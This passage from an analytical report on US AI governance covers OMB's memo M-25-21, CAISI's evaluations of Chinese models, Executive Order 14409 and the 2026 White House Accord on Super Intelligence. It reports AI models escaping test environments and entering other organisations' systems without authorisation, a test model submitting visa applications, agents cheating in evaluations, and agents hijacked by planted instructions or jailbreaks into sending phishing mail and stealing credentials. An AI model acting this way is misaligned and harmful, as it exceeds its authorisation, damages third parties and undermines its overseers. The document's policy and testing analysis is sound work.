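An agency could follow M-25-21 and still miss some privacy risks. Twelve experts convened by GAO for a March 2026 report (GAO-26-107681) identified ten privacy risks from AI. For example, a system might combine harmless pieces of data to infer someone's health, or work out whose records are in an anonymised dataset. M-25-21 directs agencies to update their privacy policies and assess effects on privacy, but GAO found that it doesn't specify which privacy risks they should consider.

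GAO also compared OMB's guidance with ten practical challenges. The guidance fully addressed two of them, staff skills and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections. It only partly addressed the other eight, which include keeping sensitive data separate, testing models without exposing personal information and making sure people understand what they are consenting to. One would expect a document meant to speed up adoption to cover training and expansion more fully.

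GAO didn't compare M-25-21 with its predecessor, M-24-10, so its findings don't show that the newer memo narrowed the earlier guidance. M-24-10 had also excluded the privacy of training data from its definition of AI risks, in almost the same words. GAO made two recommendations to OMB, which offered no comments on the draft. GAO's web page lists both recommendations as open.

### Continuity or erosion?

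Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that M-25-21 had kept many of the Biden-era practices, and he took this as a sign of wide support for guardrails. There is a good case for this reading, since agencies must still test and monitor high-impact systems and stop using those that don't comply. The Veterans Affairs entries suggest that the requirements covered many medical tools. OMB also did not reduce safety to user competence, since operator training is one of seven practices and was already included in 2024.

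There is also a strong case that protections have eroded, at least in the text of the memorandum. The duty still binds the same agencies and the list of practices looks familiar, but fewer harms trigger the presumption, and people affected by AI no longer have a right under the memorandum to notice and a human alternative.

The evidence on classification is more limited. FedScoop's reports describe two downgrades at Energy, one at EPA and a few at Homeland Security, compared with 90 uses that kept the high-impact label at Veterans Affairs alone. Energy's downgrades look defensible. Those at Homeland Security are more worrying because the tools help officials check travellers and visa applicants. The inventories also can't show how many uses agencies never labelled high-impact.

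The leadership aim explains only part of the change. The pilot exemption and easier downgrades fit that aim because they speed adoption. Dropping the equity checks more closely resembles the White House's order to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework, and a new administration might have dropped them without any competitiveness clause. The principal-basis test comes from Biden's memorandum. The 2025 version made the test more important and downgrades easier, but it still requires agencies to publish a justification for each downgrade. Customs and Border Protection gave none in the inventory for its traveller identity tool.

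## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The rules on federal AI use in M-25-21 were based on two statutes, but the US AI Safety Institute had no statute of its own, so the Trump administration was able to change its mandate with a press release in June 2025. Because the same small body worked under both mandates, its output is a fairly direct test of how a leadership aim affects safety work.

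### The institute's first remit

The Commerce Department set up the institute within NIST in November 2023, just after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order dealt at length with dual-use foundation models, which Biden defined as general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

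According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in March 2024 that she wanted it to reduce the risks of AI models and work on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. The institute also cooperated with allied governments. In late 2024 the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies in San Francisco.

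The institute's voluntary guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, had a narrower scope. It covered deliberate use of a model to cause harm, but not accidents or biased decisions about jobs and loans. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, commented on the first draft in September 2024. The institute released a second draft in January 2025, with separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

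MeriTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary research and testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results. The tests mostly measured what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The institute was therefore spending much of its effort on national security risks before Trump returned to office.

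### The six tasks of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint fits the institute poorly, since its guidance was voluntary.

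The statement gave CAISI six tasks. Some continued the earlier work and others were new.

| Subject | The institute before June 2025 | CAISI's task |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Voluntary guidelines on misuse | Voluntary guidelines and standards on the security of AI systems |
| Testing with developers | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements, and evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
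| International competition | Not among the aims Kelly described | Assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition |
| Adversaries' systems | Not among the aims Kelly described | Look for security holes, malign foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways into a system) |
| Other US agencies | A joint task force on national security testing | Develop methods and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
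| Other governments | Cooperation with allies | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology, and ensure US dominance of international standards |

Cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed on the list, but watermarking did not. Evasion of human control, the third danger in Biden's definition, isn't on the list either, at least for American models. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, so it covers a hidden tendency to deceive in a Chinese model but not in an American one.

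The words "such as" leave CAISI room to test for other risks. The word "demonstrable", which the department didn't define, may matter more. If a model writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) during a test, the risk is easy to demonstrate. Showing that a model would deceive its developers once it became more capable is much harder, even if the worry is serious. The word therefore favours harms that current tests can measure, the bias Biber would predict in an agency with several goals.

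The statement contains the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. None of the six tasks involves teaching people to use AI well, so they don't support the user-competence hypothesis.

The government renamed the body again in October 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description of CAISSI keeps the six tasks almost word for word but replaces "AI" with "SI".

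### What the Action Plan added

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The duty to publish matters because an agency told only to "assess" something can keep the results to itself. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, says the plan also made CAISI responsible for bringing AI experts into government, monitoring the field and using its findings to shape international standards.

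The plan's instruction on AI incidents, which led to NIST's November 2026 report, went beyond the June statement. As Raunak and Cihon show in *AI Incident Management* (2026), the instruction gives CAISI a role in limiting damage to critical services if AI systems fail. Such failures include ordinary malfunctions, which the "demonstrable risks" list does not mention.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. Its staff used 19 benchmarks to compare three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built the others with universities and other agencies.

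Two of the six headline findings concern security in the ordinary sense. CAISI tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by planting malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

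Three other findings were about competition with China. The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. One US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The remaining finding was that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

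Lutnick said in the release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the hijacking and jailbreaking results are still useful to anyone choosing a model. Here the leadership aim led CAISI to produce safety evidence because it made a rival look bad. The same aim gives CAISI much less reason to publish a weakness in an American model.

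### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published at least four more evaluations of Chinese models by the end of July 2026. All measured the models' capabilities, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but the other topics they covered changed.

| Evaluation | Security or safeguards | Party narratives | Cost or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
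| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes | No | No |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Moonshot AI model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The model had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1. The published results don't cover whether it would help someone commit a crime.

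The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put a number on China's lag. CAISI treated each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose ability matches a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reported ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means roughly ten times the odds of solving a task.

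In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of completing a task that V4 had a 50% chance of completing. CAISI put V4's lag at eight months because V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. In mathematics, V4 was within a few points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and a developer can't train a model on a private test, so its estimate is probably better. But outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check.

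CAISI also reported results unfavorable to American companies, which is evidence that it was not merely promoting American AI. It found that V4 was cheaper than the closest US model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the cost finding of the previous September.

The July 2026 reports put more weight on misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step without an openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI noted that these results are a lower bound on the danger, because people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

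CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute. One test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI also continued to cooperate with an ally even though its mandate mentions other governments mainly as a source of burdensome regulation.

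### Work on AI agents

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, the institute started testing how easily attackers can hijack agents, and it continued this work after it was renamed CAISI. Its private test, HijackEval, places an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain hidden instructions. The testers record whether the agent completes any part of the attacker's task. They try attacks from public sources and new ones that an automated system designs against each model.

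None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and it held out longer against the automated attacks than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models. Two years earlier, few people had agents that could send an email on their behalf, so CAISI was taking up this safety problem as it became practical.

CAISI has also asked the public for comments on deploying agents securely and published research on agents that cheat in evaluations. In early 2026 it issued draft advice on automated tests of language models and agents, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents as a basis for voluntary practice. An AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. NIST says the initiative aims for agents that people adopt with confidence, that work securely for their users and that can operate with one another. Security and adoption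 need not conflict here, because a company is unlikely to give an agent access to its email if strangers can take over the agent.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and do joint research with the companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards so that the government can test for capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. Officials from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the institute formed under Biden.

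The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in force after CAISI renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's announcement doesn't identify the terms that changed, but it lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the agreements' purposes, along with voluntary product improvements.

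By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST doesn't name the models or give the dates or results, so the count doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether any developer fixed anything because of them. The announcement doesn't give CAISI the power to delay a release. Whether it should have that power became a subject of debate later in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model.

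### Money and staff

All this comes from a very small organisation. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million and NIST's budget slides use $11 million, perhaps because they count different funds.

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI: adoption at home, adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The slides also show a planned increase to $28 million in the 2027 budget request. NIST (2026) justifies the money as necessary to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". This resembles the hypothetical agency that wins its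 budget by getting credit for adoption, except that the extra money could also pay for people who test models for biological and cyber risks.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later, which left the head of NIST as acting director. In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians or industry might influence CAISI's findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring more funding.

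By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The Associated Press story still described a halt in November. On 24 November, CAISI released draft guidance on testing, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but this does not replace published test results. The draft covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI help.

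### The same mission?

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the 2025 change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Carson pointed to the work on model evaluation, security vulnerabilities and the risks of domestic and foreign models. Carvao (2025) disagreed in an opinion article the day after the announcement. He saw the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation", and found it somewhat contradictory to hold innovators to national security standards while promising that the standards wouldn't limit them.

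Carson's view fits CAISI's testing record well. CAISI kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, added three companies, and continued the institute's biological, cyber and agent work. Axios reported early in Trump's term that the institute would probably shift from safety to acceleration, but a year later found it still testing models. The 2024 tests also concentrated on national security, so the leadership aim, which came later, can't have caused that focus.

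Carvao has the stronger argument about the remit, which no longer includes watermarking or an explicit concern with models that evade human control. But the largest change is in what the public sees. Before 2025 the institute published test results for named American models. NIST's list of CAISI's work since then includes several evaluations devoted to a Chinese model and none devoted to an American one. In those evaluations, American models serve mostly as the standard that the Chinese models fail to meet. A hospital or bank deciding whether to trust GPT-5.5 can learn a little from that, but much less than it would from a report on GPT-5.5.

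CAISI's duty to publish on Chinese models is one of the clearer effects of a competitiveness clause, because it comes straight from the Action Plan, which Trump ordered in pursuit of AI dominance. Any new administration, whatever its aims, might have made CAISI more secretive about American companies. The clause added competition work to an agency that already did national security testing, and removed from its remit a few harms it had done less work on.

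### Answers for the institute and CAISI

Like the institute before it, CAISI is required to act, but developers take part voluntarily. It focuses mainly on cyber, biological and chemical misuse, along with foreign influence and hidden weaknesses in adversaries' models. The institute covered a somewhat wider range of harms and put less emphasis on who had built the model.

The companies have no duty to take part, and CAISI's own tasks rest on a secretary's statement and a presidential plan that a later administration could replace. That could change if Congress passes one of the bills that would give CAISI legal powers. There is good evidence that CAISI does its job on Chinese models, because it publishes its methods and scores. For American models, the evidence consists of signed agreements and a total of more than 40 evaluations, with hardly any published results.

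## US pre-release testing and the voluntary accord of 2026

While CAISI was signing new testing agreements in May 2026, the White House was preparing a presidential order on the same subject, mainly because of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Mythos appeared able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. According to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Anthropic limited access to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and added 150 organisations in June.

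Trump's leadership order of January 2025 hadn't changed, but his officials now thought the technology was more dangerous. The rest of 2026 is therefore a useful test of how far a leadership aim limits the response to a new threat.

### The order Trump put off

On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine powerful models before their release. He called off the ceremony, which technology executives were to attend, a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a longer version of the remarks, in which he added that the order "could have been a blocker".

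Presidents rarely name the leadership aim so plainly as their reason for stopping a safety measure, though Trump may have had other reasons. In Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some anonymous sources said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had raised concerns.

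Twelve days later Trump signed an order after all, without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called its text nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The two notable differences BGR found were a small change in who consults whom at the Commerce Department and a shorter limit on the government's access to a model, cut from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument.

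If Trump's worry about the lead explains both changes, the government lost twelve days and up to 60 days of access to each model because of it. The lost access could matter because a month, though probably enough for automated tests, doesn't leave much time for a developer to fix a serious problem and for the government to test the model again.

### Testing for cyber danger

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has its own competitiveness clause. Its opening section credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and promises a cybersecurity effort that will enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The testing arrangement in section 3 works as follows:

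1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests for what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
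4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A model like Mythos that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in, but it can also help the software's owner repair the flaws first. Much of the order therefore tries to give defenders a head start. It directed the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities. These measures also give more organizations access to American AI, so the order's safety and leadership aims mostly align here.

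They conflict over what developers must do. Participation is voluntary, and section 3 bars reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. On the day of the signing, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models, which it said would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". However, the order does not change agencies' powers under other laws, including export control. The government made an export-control decision on Anthropic's Fable 5 model on 12 June, ten days after the signing.

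The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside the order, although CAISI's list of risks covers that danger.

Lawyers and politicians disagreed about how significant the order was. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute liked the voluntary approach but worried that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

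The agencies had 60 days to design the framework and seem to have roughly met that deadline. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the White House went through the finished version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. According to unnamed sources in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. The Commerce Department managed these reviews, even though the order gives the NSA the final say on which models are covered. Because the threshold for coverage is classified, outsiders can't tell whether a company has held back a model it should have offered for testing.

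### The Accord of 29 September

Over the summer, models' own actions became a major part of the danger, which had until then been mainly criminal misuse. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models had reached beyond the test environment. Nobody had asked these models to attack anyone outside it. Lending a model to the NSA for a month would not necessarily prevent such incidents, because some of them happened during the companies' own testing.

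Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that he and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, is not a signatory. On the same day, Trump signed the order that renamed AI "super intelligence" in official usage.

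The Accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to "four layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment.
- **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
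- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This organisation independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires companies to stop their models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". This list is longer than the June order's and brings back something close to a risk that disappeared from CAISI's remit in 2025, that of American models escaping human control. The phrase "areas like" allows for other risks, but the four layers don't mention discrimination, privacy or fraud.

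TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the Accord sets no repercussions for a company that breaks it, apparently lets companies choose their own evaluators, and doesn't require them to publish the evaluators' findings. The four layers also don't specify when a company must stop training a model or keep it off the market.

### Who sets the standards

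On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out the government's approach to AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Before the task force's first official meeting, its leaders responded by warning AI companies that late notice and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", although they had no new penalty to threaten. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

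When the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, it also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as the security of computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. They have 120 days from the charter's adoption, until about 12 February 2027.

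The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
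- also by 31 January, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The companies will write these standards themselves. The White House called them "minimum internal standards" in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. Each company's team, auditor and board committee will do the checking. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord, but the December commitments don't give that group, CAISI or any other public body the job of approving a standard or reading an audit.

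An auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" may not check whether the intended standard is good enough. Suppose a company requires that staff be alerted within 24 hours whenever a model tries to leave its test environment. The auditor runs 50 trial escapes, and the alert arrives within 24 hours every time. The company passes, even though a model that can do serious harm in 20 minutes could do it before staff are alerted.

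The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have standards to audit. The board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, when there would be little compliance to review, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### The case for partnership

Kupor told Axios that the worst thing the government could do would be to build a regulatory scheme that assumes "a static set of knowledge", because AI changes too fast. His argument has some merit, since a statute written in early 2026 might well have addressed hackers using Mythos but not models that break out of tests. The Accord covered both within weeks of the companies' disclosures, and it got six rivals to accept outside auditors.

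The speed of change is a better argument against detailed rules than against binding ones. The four layers contain no technical thresholds that could go out of date. Congress could require an auditor and a board committee by law and leave an agency to update the details. The signatories seem to accept this, since the Accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

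Curi reports that Kupor and other officials also believe audits and reports to boards carry severe consequences under securities law, which could rival traditional government oversight. A company could face lawsuits and fines if it assured investors that its controls were sound after its auditor had found the opposite. Directors who received an alarming report would also find it harder to claim they hadn't known.

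That is a real incentive, but it mainly protects investors. If a model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital couldn't use securities law to sue the developer for breaking the Accord. Liability for misleading statements can also encourage a company to say less, and the Accord doesn't require it to say anything. Consumer law may help a little more, since the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise might count as deception.

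Critics doubt that a promise is enough. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A Newsweek commentary replied that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms (summarised in *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord*, 2026). The signatories and their allies also differ in how they read the Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei calls it only "a start", while Sacks credits Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Huang said "Safety is how trust is earned" and denied that there was any conflict.

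The Accord has no enforcer of its own, as its critics say. The first deadline hasn't passed, so we don't yet know whether it will fail for that reason.

### How much the leadership aim explains

The leadership aim didn't prevent a response, but it may have shaped the response. The evidence of its influence is stronger for some features than for others.

The evidence that competitiveness shaped the accord is strongest for its voluntary form. Trump stopped the May draft over concern for America's lead in AI, the signed order excludes licensing, and Kupor described the task force's instructions as keeping America ahead, with no bottleneck on innovation, while finding a safe path forward. Compulsory reporting was at least open to Trump without new legislation, because Biden's 2023 order had used the Defense Production Act, an old emergency production law, to require developers of the most powerful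 models to report their safety test results.

Still, voluntary pledges can arise without a leadership aim. In July 2023, Biden's White House obtained a pledge from seven AI companies to conduct internal and external security testing before release, report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and research bias and privacy. The Accord keeps the testing but drops the public reports and the research, and adds board oversight and audits of the controls. Biden followed his pledge with a reporting duty about three months later, whereas Trump's task force has so far only set dates.

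The leadership aim is a weaker explanation for leaving the work to companies. CAISI's small budget would hardly have covered audits of six of the world's richest firms. But the government could have asked for more money, and officials defend company-run oversight as desirable, not as a stopgap. Industry influence is also hard to separate from the leadership aim, because those who warned about losing the lead often disliked regulation anyway.

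The leadership aim probably had the least influence on the focus on security. Mythos was dangerous because it could find software flaws, and almost any government would have started with that risk. The list of risks grew between June and September, apparently because models had begun breaking into other people's systems, while the leadership aim stayed the same. Neither document makes ordinary users' competence a safeguard, although the June order expands a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists.

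### Answers for the order and the Accord

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Federal agencies. Developers may take part. | The six companies that signed |
| Which harms count? | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems in unintended ways |
| Does the duty bind? | It binds agencies, but outsiders can't enforce it in court. It puts no testing duty on developers. | No. It has no penalty or public enforcer, though securities and consumer law may apply indirectly. |
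| What shows that someone carried it out? | A framework finished around August and reported reviews of models from three companies, with the threshold kept secret | Dates agreed on 3 December. The first falls on 31 December 2026. |

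## US AI literacy programmes and the case for user competence

The American measures so far, including the operator training in M-25-21, give the user-competence hypothesis little support. The Labor Department's programmes in AI literacy, the usual official term for the knowledge and skills needed to use AI well, fit it much better. They come directly from a leadership aim and teach workers to check what AI tools produce.

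### An order about education

Trump signed Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), on 23 April 2025, three months after his leadership order. Its stated reason for teaching young people about AI is to ensure the United States "remains a global leader in this technological revolution". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order instead used the phrase "global dominance". Section 2 of the order makes it national policy to promote AI literacy and proficiency in order to develop "an AI-ready workforce" and the next generation of innovators. The order doesn't contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm".

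The order set up a White House task force on AI education and a national competition for students and teachers. It also gave the labor secretary 120 days to seek more apprenticeships in AI-related jobs, encourage states to spend existing job-training money on AI skills, and set targets for how many young people take part in grant-funded courses. Those participation targets reward results that are easy to count, which is the practice Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about.

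The AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), added a section on workers. Several departments were to prioritise AI skills in their education and training funds, and the Treasury was to clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free. Most of the other measures concern jobs: statistics on displacement, a research hub at the Labor Department, and rapid retraining for people whose work AI takes over. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, also read the section as mainly about literacy programmes and labour-market monitoring.

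The Labor Department issued its guidance letter, *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* (2025), on 26 August, five days after the order's deadline. The letter encouraged state and local boards to spend money they already had under the Act, the main federal job-training law, on AI training, and extended the idea from young people to adults. It contains a first list of what AI literacy includes. It also states that learners should understand their accountability for what they put into AI and how they use what comes out, aprovision that later became more important.

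### What the framework teaches

On 13 February 2026 the department expanded that list into its AI Literacy Framework. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) calls it "voluntary guidance" and addressed the covering notice to state agencies, community colleges, apprenticeship bodies and others that run or fund training. It defines AI literacy as the basic competencies that let people "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", with most attention to generative AI. The framework has five content areas:

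1. **Understand AI principles.** Workers learn that models produce outputs from statistical patterns, that the same input can give different answers, and that a confident answer can be false.
2. **Explore AI uses.** They see what the tools can do at work, from drafting documents to producing forecasts and risk assessments.
3. **Direct AI effectively.** They practise giving the tool context, clear instructions and relevant data, then refining the result.
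4. **Evaluate AI outputs.** They learn to judge whether a result is accurate, complete and fit for the task.
5. **Use AI responsibly.** They learn to protect sensitive information, follow the rules of their workplace and answer for what they produce.

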